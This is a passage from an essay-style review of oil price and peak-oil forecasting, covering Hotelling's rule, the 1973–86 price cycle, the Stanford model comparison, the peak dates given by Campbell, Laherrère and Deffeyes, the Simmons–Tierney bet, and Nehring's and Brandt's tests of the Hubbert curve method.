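Here P(t) is the price after t years, c is the cost of extracting a barrel, and r is the yearly interest rate. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $20, costs $5 to extract, and the interest rate is 5 percent after inflation. The profit is $15 today. After ten years it should be $24.43, so the price should be $29.43. After twenty years the price should be about $45.

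Prices didn't behave like this. Adelman calculated that the Middle Eastern price, which became the world price, fell by more than 60 percent after inflation between 1948 and 1973. At 5 percent interest, the profit on a barrel should have more than tripled over that period. Prices soared in the 1970s, but according to Adelman and Lynch, they then fell by about 75 percent after inflation over the fifteen or so years before 1997.

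Hotelling's mathematics is correct, but the simple rule assumes a known, fixed stock of oil and a constant cost of extraction. In practice, explorers find more oil and engineers find cheaper ways to extract it. Brandt describes later versions of the theory that allow for this, in which the price can fall for decades before depletion pushes it up again. These versions are more realistic, but they are little help to a forecaster because the number of years before the price rises is unknown.

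Adelman suggested a market test. If oil in the ground gained value every year, he wrote in an article quoted by Econlib (2004), anyone could borrow money, buy a barrel, and hold it to sell later. Buyers who expected scarcity would also pay more for reserves today. He found that the value of American reserves in the ground stayed flat from 1947 to 1972.

The rule also assumes that owners compete. In 1976 investors paid about $1.60 a barrel for newly found, undeveloped oil in the North Sea. Adelman calculated that a newly found barrel in Saudi Arabia was worth about one cent to the companies that found it, although it was far cheaper to extract. The companies were to receive six cents a barrel, but only when the oil was produced, and Saudi Arabia was producing only about 2 percent of its reserves a year. Producing more would have made the price collapse. The high prices of the 1970s therefore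 showed that the exporters could restrict supply, and were poor evidence that the world was running short of oil.

### The price cycle, 1973 to 1986

Gately's figures show the delayed response. The real price of oil more than tripled in 1973–74. World demand, which had been growing rapidly, continued to grow but much more slowly. Supply from outside OPEC barely responded until 1977, when it began to rise substantially, mainly in Mexico and the North Sea. Prices then doubled in 1979–80, during the Iranian Revolution.

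This time demand fell, by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983. Production outside OPEC was 15 percent higher in 1985 than in 1980, even though prices had been dropping for most of that time. OPEC supplied whatever the others didn't, so the whole drop in sales fell on its members. Demand for its oil fell from 30 million barrels a day to less than 20 million between 1980 and 1982. Saudi Arabia repeatedly cut its own production to support the price, from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million in the summer of 1985. Then it gave up and, with some of its neighbours, began to pump more. The real price had already fallen by nearly 40 percent since 1981, and in the first six months of 1986 it fell by more than half, to about $12 a barrel.

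The economists' mechanism had worked, but the recession of the early 1980s also reduced demand, as did the removal of price controls that had shielded Americans from the full price until after 1979. The best evidence that the response was predictable is a test in which Gately fitted his demand equations to data through 1982. Given the actual prices and incomes of the next three years, which nobody knew in 1982, the equations put the six countries' demand in 1985 within 0.1 million barrels a day of the true figure of 27.5 million. Some of that accuracy was luck, because a large error for Japan cancelled smaller ones elsewhere.

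The geologists could find some support in the same figures, because high prices had mostly brought known oil to market. North Sea and Alaskan oil contributed much of the new supply, but explorers had discovered both in the late 1960s, when oil was cheap. According to Gately, the only substantial discoveries outside OPEC since 1973 were in Mexico, despite enormous spending on exploration.

### Ten models at Stanford

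Economists at first expected supply and demand to respond to higher prices faster than they did. In March 1974 Milton Friedman wrote that the Arab exporters could not keep oil at $10 a barrel for long, even if they cut their output to zero. Oil still sold for about $12 after the price collapse of 1986, although inflation had eroded the value of the dollar by then. Analysts who modeled the market in 1974–75 also thought that demand and rival supply would soon force OPEC to lower its price. When that didn't happen, most of them concluded that the new price would last. In 1978 Gately reviewed nearly two dozen models and analyses, and virtually all of them projected little change in the price over the next five years, but it doubled within two years.

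After the second shock, experts expected oil prices to keep rising. In 1980–81 Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum compared ten leading models of the oil market by running them through about a dozen scenarios, with the same assumptions about economic growth, resources and the cost of alternatives. No model projected a lower price in 2000 than in 1980 in any scenario. In a typical scenario the projections for 2000 ranged from $40 to $80 in 1981 dollars. Lynch puts the average at $160 in 2015 dollars, about four times the actual price in 2000, which was about $40 in 2015 dollars.

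The short-term projections were also poor. Only three of the ten models projected that prices would fall by 1985, and all three projected less than half the actual fall. Demand for OPEC's oil dropped by 12 million barrels a day, and only one model projected a drop close to that.

In *Oil Price Forecasting in the 1980s*, Huntington (1994) traced most of the errors up to 1986 to assumptions about economic growth and supply outside OPEC. After that, the models' treatment of how demand adjusts to prices also became a serious problem. So the economists had not modeled even the mechanism they understood best accurately enough for a twenty-year forecast.

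The economist James Griffin described another flaw in a comment published with Gately's paper. Most of the models fixed OPEC's capacity at 34 million barrels a day, roughly what its wells and pipelines could then deliver, so the price had to rise once economic growth pushed demand to that limit. But Griffin cited Adelman's estimate that OPEC could expand to 60 million barrels a day from known reserves, at a cost of about $5 a barrel. The modellers had treated current capacity as a permanent limit, much as peakists treated current estimates of recoverable oil.

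Later forecasts tended to follow current oil prices. The International Energy Workshop polled some eighty forecasting groups, and between 1981 and 1986 their median projection for the price in 2000 fell as sharply as the actual price. Manne and Schrattenholzer, who ran the poll, noted this tendency in *International Energy Workshop*. When prices rose moderately in 1989, many forecasters again predicted large increases for the following decade, as Kanovsky complained at the time in *OPEC Ascendant*. Lynch, by contrast, forecast in 1989 that real prices would fall in the 1990s, and a trade magazine called his study "heretical".

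Economic modellers made some of the same mistakes as geologists. In 1986 the geological consultancy Petroconsultants warned that production outside OPEC would begin an "unstoppable" decline well before 1990, but Adelman and Lynch reported that it was 15 percent higher ten years later. The Stanford modellers had also been too pessimistic about these countries. Adelman explained supply better than either group, but his explanation didn't yield a price forecast. He described the price of oil as the uncertain result of a contest between depletion and knowledge, further distorted by a clumsy cartel. If he was right, the modellers had little basis for projecting a price twenty years ahead.

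## Dating the world peak, 1989 to 2009

*The End of Cheap Oil* (Scientific American, March 1998), by the retired oil-company geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, forecast that world production of conventional oil would begin to decline within about ten years. Oil had been getting cheaper for most of the previous fifteen years. In *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"*, Laherrère (2008) recalled that people thought the two of them crazy because the price fell to $10 a barrel by the end of 1998. Over the next ten years, the price rose more than tenfold, and many other forecasters published their own dates for the peak.

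### How Campbell and Laherrère got their date

Campbell and Laherrère estimated a URR of about 1,800 billion barrels for conventional oil. That total consisted of 800 billion barrels already produced, 850 billion in reserves in known fields, and 150 billion they expected explorers to find.

Campbell and Laherrère rejected the reserve totals in two trade journals, which were 1,019 billion and 1,160 billion barrels. One journal gave 57 billion barrels for the former Soviet Union and the other gave 190 billion. They instead used a commercial database of some 18,000 fields and took the median estimate for each, the amount the field had an even chance of exceeding. American companies reported something closer to the amount a field had a 90 percent chance of exceeding. Adding up these lower figures gives too low a total, because the fields won't all produce so little. Errors in median estimates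 should mostly cancel out.

Campbell and Laherrère also discounted the reserves that OPEC members had added while competing for quotas in the late 1980s. Six of the eleven members had raised their figures by 42 to 197 percent, adding 287 billion barrels without any major discovery. Campbell and Laherrère accepted that some increase was justified, since the private companies that once ran these fields had probably been cautious in their estimates.

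To estimate how much oil explorers had yet to find, they credited every revision of a field's reserves to the year the field was discovered, as Campbell had done in 1997. They extended the resulting decline in discoveries to zero and checked the result in other ways, such as plotting the oil found in Africa against the number of exploratory wells. That curve flattened towards 192 billion barrels, though they thought the practical limit was 165 billion.

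With 800 billion barrels already produced and production at 23.6 billion a year, the world would reach the halfway point, 900 billion of 1,800 billion, in early 2002. Campbell and Laherrère gave a less exact date, the first decade of the 21st century, because the Persian Gulf countries could increase their output for a while and high prices might hold down demand.

"The End of Cheap Oil" (1998) argued that its forecast would hold even if its estimate of remaining oil was wrong by a few hundred billion barrels. Another forecaster, who assumed 55 percent more remaining oil, still expected a peak within fifteen years. But one of the most optimistic estimates, about twice the paper's figure, put the peak in 2020. So the forecast would hold despite a moderate error about conventional oil, but not if the paper was badly wrong about what else people would use as oil.

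In *World oil supply*, Laherrère (1999) put the total for all liquids at 2,700 billion barrels, including 700 billion from sources such as heavy oil and tar sands. At the production rates of the time, the world would not have used half of that total until the late 2010s. Campbell and Laherrère left heavy oil, tar sands and similar sources out when they dated the peak, because they doubted the industry could find the time and money to develop them quickly. Yet they expected these sources to yield the 700 billion barrels within sixty years, an average of almost 12 billion a year, or about half of world production in 1998.

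### Deffeyes's straight line

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, at first relied on other people's estimates of the URR. In *Hubbert's Peak* (2001), he calculated that world production would peak in 2001 if the URR was 1.8 trillion barrels, and in 2003 or 2004 if it was 2.1 trillion. He also promoted a method that appeared to need no such estimate, and described it in *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2002).

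The method divides Hubbert's logistic equation by cumulative production, which turns the bell curve into a straight line:

P/Q = r − (r/Qmax) · Q

Here r is the initial growth rate and, as before, P is yearly production, Q is cumulative production and Qmax is the URR. For each year, the forecaster divides P by Q and plots the result against Q. If the points lie on a straight line, the forecaster extends it until P/Q reaches zero. The value of Q at that point is the URR, and the peak should come when Q is half the URR.

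With American data from 1958 onwards, Deffeyes calculated a URR of 220 billion barrels and a peak in 1975. Production had actually peaked in 1970, but he dismissed the five-year error as the result of a small blip that year. His URR was also too low, since by Deming's count the United States had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021.

Deffeyes's 2001 book gave a world URR of 2.12 trillion barrels and a peak in about 2005. *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (Deffeyes, 2006) gives production figures that can be used to check this. The world had produced 981 billion barrels by the end of 2004 and 1,007 billion by the end of 2005, so it produced about 26 billion in 2005, or 2.6 percent of the cumulative total. If this percentage is plotted against cumulative production, a straight line through the 2005 point that reaches zero at 2,120 billion barrels starts at about 5 percent. Halfway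 along, at 1,060 billion, the line is at 2.5 percent, which means production of 26.5 billion barrels a year.

The height of this peak fits the data, but the date doesn't quite fit. On these figures, the world would have produced 1,060 billion barrels by about the end of 2007. A peak in 2005 requires either a smaller URR or a larger total for past production. In 2006 Deffeyes used a smaller URR, 2.013 trillion barrels, which he took from a graph of discoveries. He calculated that the world had passed half of that, 1,006.5 billion barrels, on 16 December 2005.

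The 2001 date may have depended on which liquids Deffeyes counted as oil. Laherrère (2002), in *Comments on the book*, complained that Deffeyes never defined "oil", although the choice of definition could change the figure for world production in 1999 by 13 percent. A production total only 5 percent larger would move the halfway point of 2.12 trillion barrels to the end of 2005.

A more basic problem is that the method places the peak in the middle of any period of flat production, whether production is flat because oil is running out or because people are buying less of it. Suppose the world produces exactly 25 billion barrels a year for ten years, while cumulative production rises from 900 billion to 1,150 billion. The ratio of annual to cumulative production falls from 2.78 to 2.17 percent. A line through those two points reaches zero at 2,050 billion barrels, and the world passes half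 of that in the middle of the ten years. This happens with any flat period because the line always reaches zero at the sum of the starting and ending cumulative totals.

World production had been flat for a long time because of weak demand. Laherrère pointed out that it did not return to its 1979 level until 1996. He wrote that the world's points fell on a straight line only from 1987, and he expected the line to become less steep. Deffeyes replied to economists that high prices could speed up movement along the line, but this assumes that the line itself does not change.

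He also said of his method, "No educated guesses go in." That was nearly true of the production points. For discoveries, which he plotted on the same graph, he subtracted OPEC's sudden reserve increases and guessed that countries reporting unchanged reserves had replaced 40 percent of the oil they pumped.

### The forecasts and the outcomes

Campbell later founded the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas (ASPO), which published revised dates for the peak in its newsletters. Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker, argued that Saudi production was near its limit, and the Texas oilman T. Boone Pickens took a similar view of world production. The Energy Watch Group was a German research group founded by a member of parliament. The UK Industry Taskforce on Peak Oil and Energy Security consisted of eight companies, including Virgin and Yahoo.

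Their opponents included the consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA) and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which both expected supply to keep growing.

OPEC's figures showed world crude production at a record high in 2013. Deming's figure of 34 billion barrels for 2018 is about 93 million barrels a day. The table compares the forecasts with total production, although some covered only conventional oil, whose production may have peaked.

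| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 1989 | Peak in 1989, shortage by the late 1990s | Production was higher in 2000, and oil fell to $10 in 1998 |
| Campbell | 1990 | Half of the oil gone by 1998 | Production kept rising after 1998 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | Conventional oil in decline before 2010 | Wrong for total production; the result for conventional oil depends on the definition |
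| EIA | 1998 | Demand of about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020 | Too high: production was 34 billion in 2018 |
| Deffeyes | 2001 | Peak in about 2005, and before 2009 | Record production in 2013 |
| Campbell | 2002 | Peak "imminent" | Record production in 2013 |
| CERA | 2005 | Supply to grow faster than demand for five years | Price rose from about $65 to $145 by mid-2008, then collapsed in the recession |
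| Simmons | 2006 | Peak possibly in December 2005 | Record production in 2013 |
| Energy Watch Group | 2007 | Peak in 2006, then a fall of several percent a year | No such decline |
| ASPO | 2007 | Peak of all oil in 2011 | Record production in 2013 |
| ASPO | January 2008 | Peak of all oil in 2010 | Record production in 2013 |
| ASPO Ireland | May 2008 | Peak of all liquids in 2007 | Record production in 2013 |
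| Pickens | 2008 | Already peaked at 85 million barrels a day | About 93 million in 2018 |
| UK taskforce | 2008 | Peak by 2013 | Production was higher in 2018 |

Some of these people were less certain than they appear in the table. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons from the hysteria about peak oil (2005-2013)* (2016) lists similar forecasts from 2003 to 2008 and notes that most came with warnings about the date.

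The peakists did better on prices than CERA, at least until the recession. Someone who believed Campbell and Laherrère in 1998 would have prepared for expensive oil, and oil did become expensive. EIA data also showed world production levelling off from 2004, which CERA's forecast gave no reason to expect.

### Simmons against Tierney

In August 2005, with oil at about $65 a barrel, Simmons predicted that the price would more than triple within five years, even after adjusting for inflation. John Tierney, a New York Times columnist, offered him a bet. Simmons staked $5,000 that the average price in 2010 would be at least $200 in 2005 dollars. Tierney and Rita Simon each put up half of the stake against him. Rita Simon's late husband, the economist Julian Simon, had won a famous bet in 1990 that the prices of five metals would fall.

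Tierney reported the result in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010). Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008 and dropped below $50 during the recession. It averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and his colleagues agreed to pay. In late December, Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) calculated that oil would have to reach $52,831 a barrel on New Year's Eve for Simmons to win.

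David Murphy of The Oil Drum, a peak oil website, objected that oil prices depend on more than depletion. Knowledge Problem's *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses* quotes him calling the economists lucky. Murphy was right that a bet on prices is a poor test of a production forecast. But the recession doesn't explain why Simmons lost, because even the record price of 2008 was well below $200.

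The bet is also weak evidence of how confident Simmons was. Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005) pointed out that he could have paid $5,800 for an option to buy oil at $70 in December 2010, and that the option would have been worth $130,000 if the price reached $200. The option was worth buying if he thought the chance of $200 oil was better than about one in twenty-two, while Tierney's bet made financial sense only if the chance was better than even. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes a message in which Simmons said he never normally bet on energy prices but "could not pass up the free publicity" for his new book.

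### New dates from the same rule

Campbell's successive dates for the peak were 1989, 2004 and 2010. A Project Syndicate column criticized peak oil theorists for making no serious attempt to find out why their earlier dates were wrong. *What Ever Happened To Peak Oil?* (2018) reports that Campbell's estimate of recoverable oil grew from 1.575 to 1.9 trillion barrels. A larger total gives a later peak, but Campbell kept the rule that production peaks near the halfway point of a fixed total. He didn't treat the growth of his estimates as a reason to expect them to keep growing.

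The criticism is less fair to Laherrère. He fitted several curves to countries with more than one wave of discovery, and by 2008 he thought the main weakness of the Scientific American article was that it covered only conventional oil. His date also moved, from "within the decade" in 1999 to about 2020 in the list compiled by Fabius Maximus.

Some forecast dates moved earlier. In July 2007 ASPO expected the peak in 2011, but in May 2008, with oil prices close to their record, its Irish branch decided the peak had already happened in 2007. Economists' forecasts had followed the price of oil in much the same way in the 1980s.

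Deffeyes moved his date both earlier and later. According to Peak Oil Debunked's *THE MANY WRONG PREDICTIONS OF KEN DEFFEYES* (2006), he suggested in 2003 that the peak might have been in 2000. In January 2004 he chose Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005, "give or take a month" in the words of an American Scientist review. After correcting this to 16 December, he wrote an article saying that his career as a prophet was over, that he was now a historian, and that by 2025 "we're going to be back in the Stone Age".

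His worst mistake was to rule out a delay. In the first chapter of his 2001 book, he conceded that he might be wrong and that "a lot of unexpectedly good news" could postpone the peak to 2010. But he later wrote that "nothing plausible" could postpone the peak until 2009, and he told readers to get used to the idea. He wrote of new technology that "most of those wheels have already been invented." He also argued that drilling deeper would mostly find gas, that the South China Sea was about the only promising region left to explore, and that a new region would take at least ten years to produce oil.

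These were reasonable points about finding more conventional oil, but he had ruled out only the delays he could think of. He also paid too little attention to how weaker demand could postpone a peak, even without new discoveries or technology.

*Peaking Oil Production*, an article published in Issues in Science and Technology in about 2005, made a more careful case. It listed ten developments that could ease the problem, starting with the possibility that the pessimists were wrong again. It recommended preparing early because preparing too soon would waste some money, while preparing too late could be disastrous. That argument holds without an exact date, but only if there is a fair chance that the peak is near and good reason to expect disaster. Even this article treated horizontal drilling as a technology that had already failed to reverse the American decline.

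### Were bad data to blame?

Peakists often replied that official reserve figures were unreliable, and they had good evidence. Sadad Al-Husseini, a former vice-president of the Saudi state oil company, called OPEC's additional 300 billion barrels "speculative resources". The National Petroleum Council, which advises the US government, also reported in its *Summary of Discussions on the Occurrence of Peak Oil Production* (2007) that inconsistent definitions and inaccurate data made supply hard to forecast, and that worries about a shortfall had merit.

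But inflated reserves can't explain why the forecasts were too early, because a forecaster who believes an inflated figure will expect too much oil and predict a later peak. Campbell blamed his earliest misses on public data he used before he knew how much governments and companies misreported, but those forecasts were also too early.

The OPEC dispute was also too small to explain the error. If Campbell and Laherrère had accepted all 287 billion barrels, their URR would have been 2,087 billion, and the halfway point would have moved from early 2002 to early 2008, which was still too soon. Campbell left out unconventional oil and future growth in known fields. Both omissions made his dates earlier, and Sorrell and colleagues criticised him for the second.

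The peakists' preferred data had a different weakness, in that few outsiders could check it. Laherrère described the technical figures as mostly confidential and available only in very expensive files. Deffeyes took the loud warnings from people connected with the database as a sign that they knew something the public didn't.

In Elektor's *The global oil depletion report* in 2009, Steve Sorrell said that forecasters should give a wide range of dates if the data are poor. He thought precise forecasts of the peak made "no sense" with such unreliable data, and that a bumpy plateau was more likely than a sharp peak.

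## How the curve method did when tested, 2005 to 2010

In 2006 researchers could not yet score a forecast that world production would peak in 2010, but they could test the method behind such forecasts on regions whose later production was already known. The method did poorly, even in regions that should have suited it well.

### Two basins, three dates

Richard Nehring, an oil resource analyst, had used Hubbert's method in the 1970s and 1980s, and his projections had consistently turned out too low. In 2006 he tested it on two of the five largest American oil provinces, the San Joaquin Valley in California (Oil & Gas Journal, *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1*, 2006) and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico (Nehring, *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-2*, 2006). He applied the method to each basin as of 1964, 1982 and 2000, and compared the projections with actual production up to 2004.

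For each date, Nehring plotted the total oil discovered against time. This curve flattens as explorers find less, and he took the level it approaches as the estimate of URR. He subtracted the oil already produced and projected production of the rest to 2020, assuming production peaks at about the halfway point and then declines at a gradually increasing rate. He did this once with the field sizes known at the time and once with Hubbert's own correction, which raises the size estimates for recently discovered fields because companies haven't finished developing them.

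In 1964 the San Joaquin Valley seemed to fit the curve method well. Discoveries had fallen from about 303 million barrels a year in 1941 to 15 million in the early 1960s. Production had peaked in 1945 at 161 million barrels and stayed close to that level until 1956, when about half of the estimated ultimately recoverable resources (URR) had been produced. The URR estimate was 8 billion barrels, or 9.5 billion with Hubbert's correction.

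Production then nearly doubled, from 123 million barrels in 1974 to a record 245 million in 1982. By then the URR estimate had risen to about 12 billion barrels, and the method implied that production would start falling fast, but production rose for three more years, to 272 million barrels. By 2000, discoveries in the valley totaled more than 16 billion barrels.

The table shows how the earlier projections compared with production in 2000. Where there are two figures, the higher one uses Hubbert's correction.

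| Basin | Data up to | Estimated URR (billion barrels) | Projected production in 2000 (million barrels) | Actual production in 2000 (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Joaquin | 1964 | 8 or 9.5 | 16 or 41 | 218 |
| San Joaquin | 1982 | 11.9 or 12.1 | about 69 | 218 |
| Permian | 1964 | 19 or 27.5 | 59 or 175 | 333 |
| Permian | 1982 | 28.5 or 30.5 | 119 or 175 | 333 |

Even the best of these projections were only slightly more than half the actual figure. The estimates from 2000 for the San Joaquin Valley were about 16.1 billion barrels, but the valley's known recoverable oil had reached 16.5 billion by 2004. The estimates from 2000 for the Permian Basin were 35.75 and 37.5 billion barrels, and known recoverable oil passed the lower one within four years.

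The third article, *HUBBERT’S* (Nehring, 2006), counted six forecasts made before the true peak and judged that all six had missed it. Five of them implied that the peak had already happened. The judgment was a little harsh on the sixth, which used the corrected 1964 data for the Permian Basin and gave a peak of 583 million barrels in 1970. The actual peak was 746 million barrels in 1974. People celebrated Hubbert's 1962 forecast for the whole country, which was also about four years early. But the Permian forecast had production falling much too fast after the peak.

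### Old fields that kept growing

The discovery curves closely predicted how much oil new fields would hold. In 1964 the uncorrected curve for the San Joaquin Valley implied that 255 million barrels remained to be found, and new fields discovered by 2000 held 287 million. For the Permian Basin the figures were 1.4 billion and 1.6 billion. Explorers had found nearly all the important fields, as geologists like Campbell would have expected.

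The extra oil came mostly from known fields. The San Joaquin Valley gained 4.3 billion barrels between 1982 and 2000, of which new fields contributed only 31 million. Nearly all the rest came from giant fields discovered by 1911. The estimated recoverable oil in one of these, Midway-Sunset, which dates from 1901, rose from 1.1 billion barrels in 1964 to 2.1 billion in 1982 and 3.6 billion in 2000. In the Permian Basin, 83 percent of the gain after 1964 came from fields found by 1950.

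Many of the San Joaquin fields contain heavy oil, which is too thick to flow easily. Companies inject steam, which heats and thins the oil so that more of it reaches the wells. By Nehring's account, they could not produce much of this oil commercially until after 1975. In the Permian Basin, companies drilled extra wells between existing ones and improved their methods of pushing out the remaining oil, such as injecting carbon dioxide.

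Nehring estimated that the San Joaquin Valley originally held at least 38 billion barrels of oil and the Permian Basin at least 95 billion. Those figures imply that the uncorrected 1964 estimates counted only about a fifth of the oil in each basin as recoverable. By 2004 the figure was around two fifths. Doubling the recoverable share adds as much to URR as discovering the whole basin again, and a record of discoveries doesn't show that the share will double.

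Campbell's practice of crediting growth to the year of discovery explains past production better, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a forecaster still has to know how much the old fields will grow. Crediting growth this way also weakens the link between discovery and production that Hubbert relied on. In 1964, production in both basins seemed to follow discovery by five to ten years. As the old fields grew, the San Joaquin discovery peak moved back from 1941 to the early 1900s, while the production peak moved later, to 1985. By 2000, the lag in the two basins was 40 to 80 years.

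Defenders of the method could reply that oil produced with steam or carbon dioxide is unconventional, and that the curve was never meant to cover it. Nehring accepted that the 1964 projections would have been fairly accurate without that oil. But he thought excluding it made the method irrelevant, since such sources had supplied most of the Western Hemisphere's new reserves for three decades. He was right as far as fuel supply is concerned, because oil produced with steam can still be made into petrol.

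Both basins should have been easier to forecast than most places. They were thoroughly explored by 1964, and neither later expanded into new territory, as the Gulf of Mexico did when companies learned to drill in deep water. A test on two basins could still be misleading, especially since Nehring called the San Joaquin Valley a special case because of its heavy oil. He also thought Hubbert's assumption had been reasonable when Hubbert made it. From 1946 to 1970, oil prices were low and stable, technology improved slowly, and old fields added little to reserves.

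### How common reserve growth was

Evidence from other regions suggests that the two basins weren't unusual. Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009) report in *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth* that growth in known fields supplied 89 percent of the additions to American proved reserves between 1978 and 1990.

Laherrère attributed this to cautious reporting rather than better technology. American companies reported such low figures, he argued, that their first estimates were bound to be too low. If that were the main cause, median estimates should have fallen about as often as they rose, but they mostly rose. Median estimates for 186 giant fields outside the United States rose by 26 percent between 1981 and 1996, more than would have been predicted from American growth rates. Estimates for large British offshore fields rose by about 50 percent on average over 27 years, and none fell.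 Estimates for smaller British fields rose by only 20 percent, and many of those for fields found since 1980 fell.

The geologist Lawrence Drew wrote that oil companies keep three sets of reserve figures: optimistic ones for selling deals, conservative ones for the banks, and middling ones for their own engineers. He added that, ironically, "all three sets of numbers are pessimistic".

In 2000 the US Geological Survey included reserve growth in its estimate of the world's oil for the first time, applying American growth rates to fields everywhere. Critics called the result wildly optimistic, but reserve growth was on track with the forecast through 2003. From 1996 to 2003, the first 27 percent of the thirty-year forecast period, known fields outside the United States added 171 billion barrels, which was 28 percent of the forecast growth. New discoveries added less than half as much and were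 well behind the Survey's forecast.

The match is weaker than it looks. In another analysis, only 175 billion of the 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide between 1995 and 2003 were reserve growth in the usual sense. The rest came from new and revised data. Saudi Arabia and Iran accounted for more than half of the growth between 2000 and 2007, and outsiders could not check their figures. Thompson and colleagues also expected growth to slow as production moved to newer, smaller and offshore fields, which tend to grow less. The evidence rules out a forecast that assumes no growth, but it isn't enough to determine how much growth to assume.

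### Bells, triangles and spikes

Nehring tested the whole method, including the estimate of URR. In a 2007 study, which he summarises in his review, Brandt tested only whether oil production follows a bell-shaped curve. He fitted three shapes to production records from each of 139 regions, ranging from American states to groups of countries: a bell (the Gauss curve), a triangle with straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall that gives a sharp spike at the peak. He also tried a lopsided version of each, and scored the fits with a penalty for extra parameters.

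Only 16 of the 139 regions fitted none of these shapes. When Brandt allowed only symmetric curves, the bell fitted best in 59 regions, and the triangle and the spike in 26 each. When he allowed lopsided curves as well, the lopsided spike fitted best in 25 regions, more than any other shape, and the lopsided bell came next with 14. So production usually rises to one main peak and then falls, as Hubbert thought, but other shapes often fit it better than the bell.

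The decline also tends to be gentler than the rise. Brandt studied 74 regions that were past their peak and weighted them by how much oil they produced. On average, production grew by about 6 percent a year before the peak and fell by about 2 percent a year after it. The rise was faster than the fall in 67 of the regions. At those average rates, production that took 12 years to double takes about 35 years to halve. This counts against symmetric forecasts, and also against predictions of sudden collapse, since a slow decline leaves more time to adapt.

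The consultancy PFC Energy studied 18 countries past their peak and found that, on average, production had started to decline after 54 percent of the estimated URR had been extracted. Brandt expected that percentage to fall as the URR estimates grew, so peaks don't necessarily come later than Hubbert's halfway rule implies. A forecaster who wrongly assumed a peak at exactly half could therefore give a date that was too late. In the world forecasts, however, the low estimates of URR mattered more.

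### Good fits and bad forecasts

A close fit to past production is weak evidence for a forecast, as Cavallo's refit in the Oil & Gas Journal had shown for the United States. Brandt describes a more extreme case, in which a researcher fitted Hubbert's equation to world production before 1970 without fixing the URR in advance. The result was a URR of 2.57 quadrillion barrels, about a thousand times the Geological Survey's estimates. Forecasters avoid such results by supplying a sensible URR themselves, but the forecast then depends mostly on that number.

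The curve method also failed over a shorter period in Britain. In 1993 two forecasters fitted a lopsided bell curve to British oil output, which had recently dipped. They forecast between 15 and 70 million tonnes for 2000. Actual production was over 130 million tonnes, higher than the peak of their curve. The dip was temporary, and much of it was due to the Piper Alpha platform disaster. Anyone looking at individual fields could have seen this, but fitting a curve to total output made the dip look like the start of the final decline. In 2001 one of the forecasters used the same model again with a new co-author, and they called it "well tested and tried".

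When a single bell curve fit a production history poorly, some forecasters added several together. Laherrère argued that four at most were enough for almost every country. The combined curves fit better, but they would do so even if the extra curves reflected nothing real. A single Hubbert curve has three adjustable numbers (its size, its width and the date of its peak), so four curves have twelve, and more adjustable numbers nearly always bring a curve closer to the data.

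The San Joaquin Valley had production peaks in 1914, 1945 and 1985. In 1964 a forecaster could have closely fitted two bell curves to the first two peaks. The third peak came from steam injection, and production figures up to 1964 contained no sign of its date or size. After 1985 the forecaster could have added a third curve and matched the whole history again, but this would not have helped predict whether a fourth peak would follow. Adding curves helps only when there is independent evidence for them, such as a new type of deposit that companies have already started to develop.

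More detailed models didn't solve the problem either. Brandt thought that models built from individual fields and projects could forecast well for three to five years, because most of the new supply was already under construction. Over longer periods, they needed so many assumptions about future discoveries and technology that they lost that advantage.

Brandt found seven American forecasts from the 1950s that put the national peak between 1960 and 1973, some of them made before Hubbert's. One, from 1953, used the same 200 billion barrels as Hubbert and reached the same date. The forecasters used different methods and all roughly anticipated the 1970 peak, although those who gave a URR set it too low. Brandt concluded that a simple curve can indicate the decade of a peak if the URR is right and nothing large disturbs the market. Those conditions are hard to meet for the world as a whole.

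### The assessment of 500 studies

Brandt's review was part of a UK Energy Research Centre project that examined more than 500 studies and reports. In the project's 2009 main report, Sorrell and colleagues concluded that conventional oil production was likely to peak before 2030, with "a significant risk of a peak before 2020". They called the assumptions behind forecasts of a later peak "at best optimistic and at worst implausible".

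A companion report, *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (Bentley, Miller and colleagues, 2009), was more pessimistic, calling a peak before 2030 very likely and one before 2020 probable. It compared fourteen forecasts, nine of which had a peak before 2030. The other five generally assumed more recoverable oil, more fuel from unconventional sources, and a steeper decline after the peak. For a given amount of oil, a later peak means a steeper decline, because a region that keeps production high for longer has less left to produce afterwards.

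The main report gave a window of 2009 to 2031 for the peak and described the date as fairly insensitive to the size of the resource, since an extra billion barrels would delay it by only a few days. But estimates of the world's conventional URR at the time ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. At three and a half days per extra billion, that range shifts the peak by 22 years, the length of the whole window, so the uncertainty about URR was still large enough to separate an immediate peak from one a generation away.

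Several of the report's warnings have held up well. Sorrell and colleagues wrote that curve-fitters had neglected reserve growth and future cycles of production, which made their forecasts too pessimistic. Both errors had appeared in the basins Nehring studied. Sorrell's group also thought it premature to call the Geological Survey's estimates discredited, and said no model could date the peak precisely.

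Their warning about declining fields was correct but made the outlook seem too gloomy. They calculated that output from existing fields was falling by at least 4 percent a year, so companies had to add about 3 million barrels a day of new capacity every year to keep production level, the equivalent of a new Saudi Arabia every three years. Yet world production was higher in 2018 than in 2008, so companies had more than replaced the lost output.

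The forecast for 2020 is harder to score. The report attached no number to "significant risk", so it is compatible with either outcome. *How reasonable are oil production scenarios from public agencies?* (Jakobsson, Söderbergh and colleagues, 2009) criticised official forecasts. The peak oil blog Energy Skeptic, introducing a summary of the paper, conceded that those forecasts were on target in 2014. World output that year was about 88 million barrels a day of crude oil and natural gas liquids. This total includes tight oil, which may or may not count as conventional. Sorrell and colleagues excluded "shale oil", but in 2009 that term often meant oil made by heating a different kind of rock.

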